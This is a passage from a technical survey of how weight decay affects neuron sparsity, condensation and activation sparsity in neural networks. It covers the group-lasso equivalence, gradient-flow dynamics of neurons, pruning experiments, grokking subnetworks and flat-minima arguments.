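The theorem also shows how to measure a neuron's size. The length of w alone is arbitrary, so methods that rely on it can give arbitrary results. Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, pruned a small classifier with 200 hidden neurons by penalising the lengths of input weights. When they rescaled the classifier without changing its function, the same penalty removed from 23% to 62% of the neurons, depending on the scale. Their own method first sets each neuron's input weights to length 1 and then penalises its output weights. It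 removed between 49.4% and 49.9% of the neurons at every scale.

### From squared weights to a penalty on whole neurons

At the minimum, the weight-decay penalty for a layer is

(λ/2) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²) = λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖

The product ‖wᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, which we call the neuron's effect, limits how much the neuron's contribution can change when x changes. If we scale every wᵢ to length 1 and move its old length into vᵢ, the penalty becomes λ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖. Statisticians call this a group lasso. It applies the ordinary lasso's L1 penalty to the lengths of groups of weights instead of to single weights. Here, each group is all the output weights of one neuron.

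Because the lengths are not squared, the penalty acts on whole groups the way L1 acts on single weights, and it can push a weak group to exactly zero.

This happens even with a single neuron that has one input weight w and one output weight v. Let s = vw be the neuron's effect and a its target, with loss ½(s − a)² and squared penalty (λ/2)(v² + w²). When the two weights are balanced, the penalty equals λs. The total ½(s − a)² + λs is lowest at s = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, a neuron with target 1 ends up with effect 0.9, and both of its weights are about 0.95. A neuron with target 0.05 ends up at zero. An L1 penalty on a single weight gave the same results, although the penalty here is squared. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) gives the same reduction for a linear network with one such pair of weights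 per input, where weight decay becomes the ordinary lasso.

This happens because the loss increases v in proportion to w, and w in proportion to v, so it increases small weights only slowly. When both weights are small and equal, the loss makes each grow at a rate of about a, while weight decay shrinks each at rate λ. The neuron therefore grows if a is larger than λ and shrinks if a is smaller.

According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version of this equivalence appeared in 1998 but was not widely known until its rediscovery in 2015.

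### Few directions rather than few neurons

Suppose a layer must produce an output that grows with x in one direction, and consider only inputs on which all the neurons fire, so that each neuron is linear. One neuron whose input weights point in that direction can produce the output with an effect of 1 and a weight-decay penalty of 1. Two neurons whose input weights point 60 degrees to either side can produce the same output, because their sideways parts cancel. But each contributes only cos 60° = ½ of its effect in the needed direction, so each needs an effect of 1, and their total penalty is 2.

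In general, the pair's weight decay penalty is 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between each neuron and the direction midway between them. The penalty is 1.15 at 30 degrees and 1.015 at 10 degrees, so aligning the neurons reduces it much more when they are far apart than when they are already close.

However, replacing the single neuron with ten neurons that point the same way and have an effect of 0.1 each leaves both the output and the penalty unchanged, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. The penalty therefore favours few distinct directions, not strictly few neurons. A thousand neurons that share five directions can have exactly the same penalty as five neurons. Researchers call this alignment neuron condensation, and *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) follows it through the training of two-layer networks.

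Copies of a neuron add no extra weight decay penalty only if their output weights also point the same way. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, scaled to length 1, but one adds 1 to the first entry of the output and the other adds 1 to the second. Their combined penalty is 2, while a single neuron that adds 1 to both entries has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) call this neuron sharing in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*. They prove that merging two neurons that serve separate outputs lowers the total objective whenever their input weights are close enough.

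Neuron sharing makes it harder to argue that weight decay improves interpretability. The pressure that reduces the number of directions also favours neurons that contribute to several outputs, so a neuron in a layer with fewer neurons may still have more than one function.

A different penalty would favour one neuron over several copies with the same total effect. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) shows that for ReLU networks with a single output, penalising the unsquared lengths of both input and output weights is equivalent to penalising the square roots of the neurons' effects. The penalty is then 1 for one neuron with effect 1, and 2 × √½ ≈ 1.41 for two copies with effect ½ each.

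### Squared ReLU, GELU and gated layers

With squared ReLU, ordinary weight decay already makes copies expensive. Doubling the input of squared ReLU multiplies its output by four, so it is homogeneous of degree two. Multiplying w by c now requires dividing v by c², and the quantity that stays fixed is s = ‖v‖‖w‖², which plays the part of the neuron's effect. If u is the length of w, then v must have length s/u², and the cost is

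½(u² + s²/u⁴)

Setting the derivative to zero gives u⁶ = 2s². Substituting this back gives a minimum weight decay penalty of about 0.945 · s^(2/3), with w √2 times as long as v. Kulick and colleagues prove more generally that, for an activation function of degree p, the penalty grows as the effect to the power 2/(p + 1).

When the weight-decay penalty is proportional to the effect raised to a power below 1, splitting the effect across more neurons increases the total penalty. The table gives the penalty for a total effect of 8, with the squared-ReLU penalties expressed as multiples of 0.945.

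| Number of identical neurons | Effect of each | Cost with ReLU | Cost with squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5.04 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

For squared ReLU, then, the penalty does favour few neurons. It also pushes a neuron towards zero and keeps it there once its weights are small enough, however useful the neuron might have become. The loss gradient on each weight scales with the product of two of the neuron's weights, whereas decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its own size. Decay is therefore the stronger effect when the weights are small.

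*Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same pattern for a number written as a product of K factors. Weight decay on the factors amounts to penalising the absolute value of the product raised to the power 2/K. A ReLU neuron behaves like the case K = 2 and a squared-ReLU neuron like K = 3. In one example, the target is 1 and training starts at −1, so the product has to pass through zero, which it never does under plain gradient descent with a small step size.

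Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, point out that recovering an exact L1 penalty for activation functions of higher degree requires a non-standard penalty on the input weights. For squared ReLU, the penalty would use the fourth power of those weights.

The exact argument fails for GELU because GELU isn't homogeneous. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.84 to 1.95. Rescaling a GELU neuron therefore changes its function, so the step in the proof that lowers the penalty without raising the loss no longer works. However, GELU is close to ReLU for large pre-activations and to z/2 for pre-activations near zero, and both of those functions are homogeneous. A GELU layer may therefore behave roughly as the theorem predicts, but this isn't guaranteed.

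The argument still applies in part to SwiGLU. Its neurons compute v · SiLU(w·x) · (u·x). SiLU isn't homogeneous, so rescaling u or v can't offset a rescaling of w. But the factor u·x is linear, so multiplying u by c and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged. The penalty is smallest when u and v have equal lengths, and they then contribute ‖u‖‖v‖ to it, while w still contributes ½‖w‖². Weight decay therefore keeps an L1-type penalty on part of each SwiGLU neuron. In ReGLU, which uses ReLU in place of SiLU, all three vectors can be rescaled against one another without changing the output, and the minimum penalty is 1.5(‖u‖‖v‖‖w‖)^(2/3), as in the case K = 3.

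Normalisation causes a further problem, whatever the activation function. Transformers usually multiply the normalised token vector by a learned scale before the feed-forward layer, and some training recipes exempt this scale from decay. In that case, multiplying the scale by 10 and dividing all the layer's input weights by 10 would lower the penalty and leave the model's output unchanged. Because this rescaling can be repeated indefinitely, the objective strictly speaking has no minimum, and the argument holds only for a fixed value of the scale.

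### Splines, convex programs and bounds on width

The equivalence is easiest to picture in a network with one input and one output. The output of a ReLU neuron with a bias is flat up to some point and then rises or falls in a straight line, so the neuron adds one bend to the network's graph. The slope changes at the bend by |v||w|, which is the neuron's effect. If no two neurons bend the graph at the same point, the penalty is the sum of the sizes of these changes. Parhi and Nowak use this to show that weight decay favours graphs made of a few straight pieces.

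Statisticians had already studied almost the same problem. L1 trend filtering fits a curve to noisy data by penalising the absolute changes in its slope, and it is a discrete version of locally adaptive regression splines. Building on work by Parhi and Nowak, Zhang and Wang describe how a two-layer ReLU network matches these splines if it is wide enough and has an additional, unpenalised linear term. With n data points, the best fit needs at most n − 1 bends, so a minimiser with n − 1 neurons exists however wide the network is.

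The match also gives an accuracy guarantee. For functions whose smoothness varies from place to place, the error of these splines shrinks as n^(−4/5), while methods whose predictions are linear in the data, such as kernel smoothing, can't do better than n^(−3/4).

But a sparse minimiser need not be the only one. Take the four data points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). One neuron that bends the graph at x = 0.5 and raises its slope from 0 to 1 fits them exactly, with a penalty of 1. Two neurons that bend it at 0.25 and 0.75, each raising the slope by ½, also fit exactly and have the same total penalty, even though they are not copies of each other. If the penalty also covers the biases, it is 1.118 for the single neuron and 1.140 for the pair, which slightly favours the single neuron.

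Shenouda and colleagues describe work by Ergen and Pilanci, among others, that makes the minimum easier to study by rewriting the training of a shallow ReLU network with weight decay as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. This is possible because a ReLU neuron can fire on only finitely many subsets of a finite dataset, and it is linear once the subset is fixed. The convex problem contains a group-lasso penalty, which confirms the equivalence in another way, but it is very large because it has to account for so many subsets.

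Shenouda and colleagues derived bounds on the width a minimiser needs. For a two-layer network with N training examples and D outputs, some minimiser uses no more than N² or ND neurons, whichever is smaller. A sharper bound applies to any layer of homogeneous units inside a deep network. Let r₁ be the number of independent directions in the neurons' activations across the training set, and r₂ the same number for the layer's outputs. Then some equally good network has at most r₁r₂ neurons in that layer, and it can be found by solving a convex lasso problem.

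They tried this on image classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. For a 512-neuron layer in VGG-19, both numbers were about 10, which gives a bound of about 100. The lasso reduced the layer to 99 neurons, while accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90% and the sum of squared weights hardly changed. In an AlexNet, one layer shrank from 4,096 neurons to 555, but another shrank only from 9,216 to 8,208.

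The VGG-19 result supports the theory but also shows its limits. A solution with 99 neurons existed and was as good by the measure weight decay penalises, but ordinary training with weight decay had found one with 512 neurons.

The bound may be of little use for transformers. In T5-Base, r₁ can be as large as 3,072 and r₂ as large as 768, so their product can reach about 2.4 million, far more than the 3,072 neurons in the layer. If r₁ and r₂ were equal, each would have to be about 55 or less for the bound to rule anything out.

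### Whether ordinary training finds the sparse solutions

Yang and colleagues accept that weight decay has sparse minimisers but argue that gradient descent rarely reaches them. Kulick and colleagues note that the smooth form of the penalty yields exact zeros only in the limit of infinite training, so a neuron's weights can become tiny but not zero.

PathProx, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, minimises the equivalent objective in a way that can produce zeros. At each step it does the following for every neuron:

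1. It moves w and v along the gradient of the loss, without any penalty.
2. It rescales w to length 1.
3. It shortens v by a fixed amount, the learning rate times λ, and sets v to zero if it was already shorter than that.

If the learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, the fixed amount is 0.0001. If v has length 0.00005, PathProx sets it to zero, while weight decay reduces its length to 0.000049995. PathProx also adjusts the balance between layers after each step, which helped but was not essential.

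The researchers compared the two methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The units in VGG19 are mostly channels, not single neurons.

| Data and network | Accuracy, weight decay (%) | Accuracy, PathProx (%) | Active units, weight decay (%) | Active units, PathProx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of MNIST, 3 layers | 90.87 | 91.46 | 100 | 99.92 |
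| MNIST, 6 layers | 98.29 | 98.21 | 100 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 90.41 | 90.79 | 100 | 48.3 |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 94.68 | 95.51 | 100 | 44.0 |

PathProx switched off more than half of the units in the two VGG19 networks without losing accuracy. But it removed almost none on MNIST, possibly because Yang and colleagues chose the settings for accuracy rather than sparsity. The VGG19 figures varied a lot between runs, with errors of 11 and 14 percentage points.

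If only an exact zero counts as inactive, ordinary weight decay will score 100% almost automatically, so the column of 100s may include many neurons that are too weak to matter. A further experiment counts a neuron as inactive when its effect is below 0.00001. On MNIST, with 800 neurons per layer and up to 30,000 training steps, ordinary weight decay found only solutions with more than 64% of neurons active, while PathProx found much sparser ones. Some neurons had therefore become inactive under weight decay, though far fewer than the objective allows.

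Yang and colleagues also checked that the optimiser was responsible. When they applied ordinary gradient descent to the rewritten objective, which uses products of lengths, training progressed at about the same rate as with standard weight decay. Only the step that shortens and cuts off v made a difference.

Zhang and Wang found a similar gap when they fitted curves of varying smoothness with two models. One was an ordinary ReLU network, and the other added together the outputs of many small ReLU networks. Under weight decay, most of the small networks shrank towards zero, and their combined fit resembled trend filtering. The ordinary network's fit was more like a smoothing spline, which doesn't adapt to local changes.

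Longer training can close the gap, at least on a tiny problem. Shenouda and colleagues generated 50 data points from a random network with five ReLU neurons, then trained networks with 150 neurons to fit them, using Adam for two million steps. With no penalty, 130 neurons remained active. With an L1 penalty 85 did, and with weight decay only 5 did, the same number as in the network that generated the data. For each penalty, the researchers used the largest coefficient that still let the network fit the data exactly. This made the L1 coefficient a thousand times smaller than the one for weight decay, so the results for the two penalties are only roughly comparable.

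That result is unlikely to carry over to AdamW. The learning rate was 0.002 and the decay coefficient was 10⁻⁶. If the decay had been separate from the gradient step, as it is in AdamW, it would have shrunk a weight by only 0.4% over the whole run. So the penalty must have passed through Adam's rescaling, which enlarges small gradients once the network fits the data.

AdamW could also weaken the L1-type penalty itself. Xu and colleagues analysed an optimiser that, somewhat like Adam, divides each step by a quantity that shrinks along with the weights. If this division fully cancels the factor that makes small weights learn slowly, the penalty on a product of two weights grows with the product's size to the power 1.5 instead of 1. The penalty's gradient then fades as the product approaches zero, so it no longer forces the product to become exactly zero. A constant in the denominator, like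 Adam's ε, restores an L1 term proportional to that constant. Xu and colleagues describe AdamW as inducing sparsity, but ε is usually so small that the L1 term could be slight. Their theorem covers products of identical factors, not real neurons, so it only gives a reason to doubt that the penalty acts like L1 in transformers.

Kulick and colleagues provide a test on a real language model, OPT-1.3B. They used the group-lasso penalty to rank the neurons in its ReLU feed-forward layers, removed the lowest-ranked ones and then retrained each layer. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.6 before pruning to 19.5 with 20% of the neurons removed, 29.1 with 40%, 47.7 with 60% and 114.2 with 80%.

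If training had already concentrated each layer's computation in a minority of its neurons, removing the weakest fifth should have done little damage. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights gave a perplexity of 24.4 at the same 20%, so a better pruning method might do less damage. But OPT-1.3B looks much more like layer A of the earlier example, where many neurons each matter on some tokens, than like layer B.

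## How weight decay gathers or removes neurons during training

In the experiments so far, training with ordinary weight decay mostly stopped well short of a sparse minimum. We can see why by following individual neurons through training. Neurons that fire on some of the training data can turn towards a few shared directions, which is called neuron condensation. Weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons that fire on none of the data, without changing their direction.

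*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* follows both kinds through a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖx + bₖ)

Training minimises the mean squared error plus (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights and biases.

### The forces on one neuron

The input is a single number, so a neuron's input weight and bias form a point (w, b) in a plane, at distance r from the origin and angle θ. The angle determines which inputs make the neuron fire, while r and the output weight v determine how strongly it acts. Its effect, as defined earlier, is A = |v|r.

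Write eᵢ for the error on training example i, which is the network's output minus the correct answer. The paper then defines a residual correlation field:

q(θ) = average over i of eᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ cos θ + sin θ)

For each direction θ, the field q measures how well the current errors match the output of a neuron of length 1 pointing in that direction. If q is negative, the network's output is on balance too low where such a neuron fires, so a neuron with a positive output weight would help reduce the errors.

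Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under gradient flow, each neuron obeys three equations, in which q′ is the slope of the field:

dv/dt = −2r q(θ) − λv

dr/dt = −2v q(θ) − λr

dθ/dt = −2(v/r) q′(θ)

In the equations for v and r, the error can make the neuron grow or shrink, while weight decay always shrinks it. The difference v² − r² falls as e^(−2λt), so the two lengths gradually become equal during training, as in the neural balance theorem.

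The equation for θ doesn't contain λ because weight decay pulls a neuron straight towards the origin, which doesn't change its direction. Only the errors turn neurons, towards troughs of the field if their output weights are positive and towards peaks if they are negative.

If the network fitted its data perfectly, q would be zero everywhere and no neuron would turn. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. With a single training example y, the error settles near

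e = −λy/(K + λ)

where K measures how strongly the output responds to a gradient step. K is larger when the weights are larger. With λ = 0.001 and K = 1, the output falls about 0.1% short of the target. If decay has reduced K to 0.1, it falls about 1% short. Decay therefore acts on directions indirectly, by leaving a small persistent error that pulls neurons towards a few of them.

### Fitting, compression and condensation

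The network starts with large random weights, so K is much larger than λ. It fits the training data quickly, before its neurons have changed direction much, and only the small error caused by weight decay remains.

During compression, decay shrinks the neurons. At first K falls roughly as e^(−2λt), so the error grows as e^(2λt) and the field strengthens by the same factor in every direction. With n training examples, the field generally has at most 4n peaks and troughs, which limits the directions where neurons can gather.

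The field stops growing when its pull balances decay. For a neuron with a positive output weight and v = r, the effect changes as

dA/dt = −2A(λ + 2q(θ))

The neuron grows if q is below −λ/2 and shrinks if q is above it. Surviving neurons with stable effects therefore have q of about −λ/2.

In the last stage, condensation, the neurons' effects hardly change and the troughs move slowly. Neurons near the same trough converge on it, and the angles between them shrink exponentially.

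The main experiment used 200 neurons and four training points, at x = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The target function is zero in the middle and rises with a slope of 0.2 on either side, so two neurons are enough to represent it. The researchers trained for 80,000 epochs, each a single step on all four points, with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

The training error reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. By epoch 16,000 their effects had nearly stopped shrinking, but the spread of their directions had only begun to narrow. By epoch 80,000 the neurons that still fired had formed tight groups, and the output also closely matched the target between the training points. The error on new inputs fell long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking.

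According to the equations, condensation took so much longer than fitting because small angles in a trough of depth λ/2 shrink at a rate of only about λ per unit of time. With these settings they halve about every 6,900 steps, so the last 64,000 steps reduce them by a factor of about 600.

Without weight decay, the same network fitted the points quickly and its neurons never condensed. A network that started with much smaller weights (a standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.12) did condense without decay, though it fitted the data more slowly. Weight decay is therefore only one way to produce condensation. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes how small starting weights produce it in the opposite order, with neurons gathering into a few groups early and the number of groups growing as the network fits more detail.

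Weight decay did not always gather the neurons along the fewest possible directions. In the main experiment, a weak third group formed near 90 degrees, where a neuron's input weight is zero and its output is constant. On other targets with three bends, the neurons also formed more groups than were needed to fit the target.

Condensation doesn't imply activation sparsity either, since neurons that share a direction all fire on the same inputs.

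### What the theorems assume

The paper proves results about each stage separately, all for gradient flow with one input and squared error:

- The fitting theorem applies as the width goes to infinity, with a fixed set of distinct training inputs and starting weights in a certain range of sizes.
- The compression theorem assumes that no neuron starts or stops firing on any training example and that v and r stay within a fixed ratio. It also requires the field at the neurons' own directions to be weak compared with λ, so it covers only the early part of this stage.
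- The condensation theorem assumes that v and r are exactly equal, that the trough stays deep enough and moves slowly, and that the neurons are already near it. All of them must also keep firing on the same training examples.

The theorems therefore don't prove that neurons with random starting directions will reach a trough; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. In a language model, the inputs to a feed-forward layer have hundreds or thousands of entries and change as earlier layers learn, and the optimiser is usually AdamW. So the equations are best read as showing that weight decay can cause condensation, without estimating how much occurs in such a model.

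### Neurons that fire on no training input

If a neuron fires on none of the training examples, q and its slope are both zero at the neuron's angle. The equations then leave only decay, so v and r each shrink as e^(−λt). The neuron's effect is their product, so

A(t) = A(0) e^(−2λt)

The effect halves whenever t increases by ln 2/(2λ). In the 200-neuron experiment, this is about 347 units of time, or 3,466 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. After 80,000 steps, about one ten-millionth of the original effect is left. The effect never reaches zero, and the neuron keeps its original direction. The inactive neurons in the experiment remained scattered while the others condensed.

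The formula also applies to AdamW, because a weight whose gradient stays at zero soon changes only through decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an inactive neuron's effect would halve about every 11,600 steps, leaving about 0.25% of it after 100,000 steps.

These neurons already output zero before weight decay shrinks their weights. Decay doesn't switch them off, because shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the sign of wx + b unchanged. Activation sparsity therefore stays the same.

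In the two-layer network, the inputs are fixed, so an inactive neuron stays inactive. In a transformer, earlier layers change the token vectors that a neuron receives, so an inactive neuron may become active, as many did in the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model. But the longer a neuron has been inactive, the smaller its weights are, and small weights grow slowly at first.

### Alignment in a small transformer

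The same paper reports an experiment on a two-layer transformer. The model received nine numbers, two of which were instructions for how much to add to or subtract from a third. It trained on 14 of the 16 possible pairs of instructions and had to generalize to the other two. The researchers trained it twice with AdamW from the same starting weights, once without weight decay and once with a coefficient of 0.8, eight times the typical value for language models.

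With weight decay, the query and key matrices shrank and many of their rows aligned. Attention uses these matrices to determine how much each token draws on the others. The model was also substantially more accurate on the two unseen pairs. Each feed-forward layer had 1,200 ReLU neurons, but the paper doesn't report whether they aligned.

Alignment of query and key weights may also have a different cause. No activation function separates the two matrices, so the attention scores depend only on their product. A squared penalty on both matrices favours a low-rank product, whose rows lie along few independent directions. Aligned query and key rows are therefore weak evidence about feed-forward neurons, and sweeps of weight decay in full transformers are a more direct test of how it affects them.

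### Filters that vanish under Adam

Researchers had seen weight decay remove whole units well before this analysis. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained image networks with seven convolutional layers and found that many filters stopped responding to any training image. A filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it is comparable to a neuron. The table compares penalties with a coefficient of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). SGD is gradient descent on small batches, here with momentum.

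| Optimiser and penalty | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test error (%) | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Adam, no penalty | 3 | 11.0 | 0 | 40.3 |
| Adam, L2 | 71 | 10.5 | 47 | 36.6 |
| Adam, decoupled decay | 40 | 11.2 | 3 | 36.2 |

Weight decay with equal coefficients can differ in strength here. The decoupled decay multiplied each weight by 0.9999 at every step, at first without scaling the decay by the learning rate. At Adam's initial learning rate of 0.001, this is as strong as the decay in PyTorch's AdamW with a coefficient of 0.1.

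Mehta and colleagues give two reasons for the high figures under Adam. The first is that networks trained with Adam had more selective filters in the later layers, meaning the filters responded to fewer images. A selective filter rarely receives a gradient from the data, but the penalty acts on it at every step. The second is that Adam rescales the L2 penalty, as described earlier. When no other gradient is left, this rescaling nearly cancels the penalty's small size.

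Suppose a weight of 0.2 receives no gradient from the data, the learning rate is 0.001 and the penalty coefficient is 0.0005. Adam with L2 initially moves the weight by about 0.001 per step, so the weight can lose most of its value within a few hundred steps. AdamW removes 0.00005% of the weight per step and would take about 1.4 million steps to halve it.

Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues independently found the same effect in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018). On handwritten digits, Adam with L2 regularization reduced the input weights of 70% of 1,000 hidden neurons to almost zero, while SGD with momentum did so for none. Networks that started with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 neurons kept 291, 300 and 288. This is unusually clear evidence that the number of neurons left after training can be almost independent of the layer's width.

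On CIFAR-10, Yaguchi and colleagues could remove 53% of a network's parameters after training with Adam and L2 regularization, but none after training with AdamW. Mehta and colleagues did find inactive filters with decoupled weight decay, but the two studies may have used very different decay strengths. They also used different criteria, one based on activations and the other on whether the weights were nearly zero.

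Harder tasks left fewer filters inactive. When Mehta and colleagues trained the same type of network on computer-drawn objects, 70% of filters became inactive with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones. On ImageNet, the figure was 0.2% or less. Larger batches also kept more filters active, because each batch was more likely to contain an image that activates a selective filter. On CIFAR-100, the share of inactive filters fell from 57% with batches of 20 images to 29% with batches of 160.

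Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) later used the effect to make networks smaller in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*. They used an extra penalty and added noise to increase the number of dead units, and deleted the units as they died. They put the penalty in the loss because this produced more dead units than decoupled decay of the same strength. On ImageNet, they removed about 62% of the units in a ResNet-50, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%.

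*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that AdamW has widely replaced Adam with L2. Language models therefore usually train without the interaction between Adam and L2 that removed most of these filters. They also train on a hard task with large batches. Both conditions protected filters in these experiments, so 70% of a language model's neurons are unlikely to vanish in the same way.

### Small subnetworks in grokking

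Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a more extreme reduction during grokking. Their networks had 1,000 ReLU neurons and received 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. Each network had to learn to output the product of three of these numbers without being told which three. It first fitted its 1,000 training examples while performing at chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%.

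Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons the network needed by removing those with the smallest input weight norms first, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number needed fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise, and ended at six in three runs and eight in two. Eight neurons can solve the task by handling one combination each of the three relevant numbers' values, and the researchers also constructed a solution with six. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of the five runs reached it.

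The surviving neurons were about as large as the others until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the rest slowly decayed. This may be because, in the equations for the two-layer network, a neuron's growth rate depends on its direction. If a neuron happens to point in a useful direction, the gap in size between it and the others grows exponentially. With 40 inputs, few neurons start close to a useful direction, which may be why only a handful grew large here, whereas many neurons shared each direction in the experiment with one input.

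This result is evidence of neuron concentration because the researchers removed neurons and checked the predictions. But the network had only one behaviour to learn, so the neurons needed for that behaviour were the only ones it needed. A language model has many behaviours, and each could depend on few neurons even if the model needs nearly all of them.

Merrill and colleagues attribute the reduction to weight decay, but their additional runs weakened the decay without removing it. Later work supports a role for weight decay but does not show that it acts alone. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons falls while a network memorises, then rises, and that the rise starts sooner with stronger decay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) also reports that many neurons become inactive during grokking, and attributes this to weight decay combined with the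 size of the starting weights.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) again used the task of computing a product of a few hidden inputs. With the decay coefficient fixed, varying the learning rate fourfold changed the time to grokking about fourfold, but changed the overall size of the weights at grokking by only about 3%. A process driven by decay should behave this way, because the shrinkage depends on the learning rate times the number of steps.

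*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports networks that again ended with about seven active neurons on this kind of task, with about 71% of neurons dead in the best runs. Those networks had extra mechanisms, including one that regulates how often each neuron fires, so the result is better evidence of how few neurons the task needs than of what weight decay does.

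*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) cites Merrill and colleagues among studies that link activation sparsity to generalisation. Merrill and colleagues actually counted the neurons needed to reproduce the network's predictions, which is a different measure because a network can need only six neurons while hundreds of others still fire.

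## The view that noise and flat minima favour inactive neurons

The equations for condensation describe how neurons shrink and turn, but they don't determine how many fire on a given input. The third explanation of activation sparsity is about that number. Each training step uses the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the steps are noisy. On this view, the noise drives the weights away from solutions that small changes in the weights would spoil, and a network with few active neurons is less sensitive to such changes.

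### Why an inactive neuron makes the loss flatter

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each weight. Adding independent noise with variance s² to each weight raises the loss on average by about ½s² times this trace.

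A ReLU neuron that is inactive on a token adds nothing to the layer's output for that token. Its activation stays at zero when its input weights change slightly, and changing its output weights has no effect because the layer multiplies them by zero.

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng et al., 2023) builds on this observation. Its central concept is gradient sparsity, where most neurons are at a point where their activation function has zero slope. For ReLU this is the same as activation sparsity, but for other activation functions the two can differ.

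On this view, gradient noise moves the weights of early layers at every training step, so later layers train on inputs that keep shifting, somewhat like adversarial perturbations. Neurons whose activation function has zero slope at their current input don't pass small shifts on. At a flat minimum, small changes to the early weights barely raise the loss, so the later layers must already tolerate these shifts. Gradient sparsity, meaning that many neurons have zero slope, is one way to do so.

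To connect flatness to a count of neurons, Peng and colleagues (2023) show that for a well-trained model with cross-entropy loss, the total curvature is approximately the average squared gradient on single examples. For one token, the input weights of a layer contribute

‖x‖² Σᵢ gᵢ² σ′(pᵢ)²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron i's output and σ′(pᵢ) is the slope of its activation function. With ReLU the slope is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest. The contribution is therefore ‖x‖² times the number of active neurons times their average squared gradient.

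### Sensitivity with 30 and 500 active neurons

If a token vector has 768 entries and a squared length of 768, and gᵢ is 0.01 for every active neuron, each active neuron contributes 768 × 0.0001 = 0.0768. The table's last column gives the average rise in loss after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input weight.

| Active neurons | Gradient on each output | Contribution of input weights | Rise in loss |
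|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.00012 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 38.4 | 0.0019 |
| 500, with smaller output weights | 0.0006 | 0.14 | 0.000007 |

If the gradients are equal, the layer with 500 active neurons is about 17 times as sensitive as the one with 30, but that is a strong assumption. In the last row, the output weights are 17 times smaller, so 500 neurons that contribute in the same direction produce the same total output as the 30. The gradient on each neuron falls by the same factor, and the input weights become less sensitive than with 30 neurons.

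But the output weights become more sensitive, because 500 activations now multiply them instead of 30. Rescaling each neuron trades one kind of sensitivity for the other, and the lowest total achievable is the same for 30 neurons as for 500. Flatness therefore penalises neurons that fire without helping or that cancel each other out, but not neurons that split the same computation between them. The weight-decay penalty on ReLU neurons likewise does not penalise splitting a neuron into copies.

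### Normalisation, shared weights and singular values

A network could also become flatter by shortening x. Layer normalisation prevents this by fixing the length of x, but only if its learned scale is switched off, as the theorem assumes. Peng and colleagues (2023) suggest that the mixing layers of MLP-Mixer stay dense because they have no layer normalisation directly in front of them. Li and colleagues attributed this to the narrowness of those layers. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

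Flatness can also come from smaller gradients. In a ViT, the squared gradients on neuron outputs grew during training, which counts against this explanation. In T5, they dropped rapidly before levelling off, so some of T5's flatness may come from smaller gradients rather than sparsity.

Transformers raise a further difficulty because all tokens share the same weights, and gradients from different tokens can cancel. The 2023 theorem avoids this by assuming that training adds separate random noise to the weights for each token, which standard training doesn't do. Peng and colleagues (2026) drop the added noise and imagine a network with a separate copy of the feed-forward weights for every token. Their formula is exact, but only for the flatness of this imagined network.

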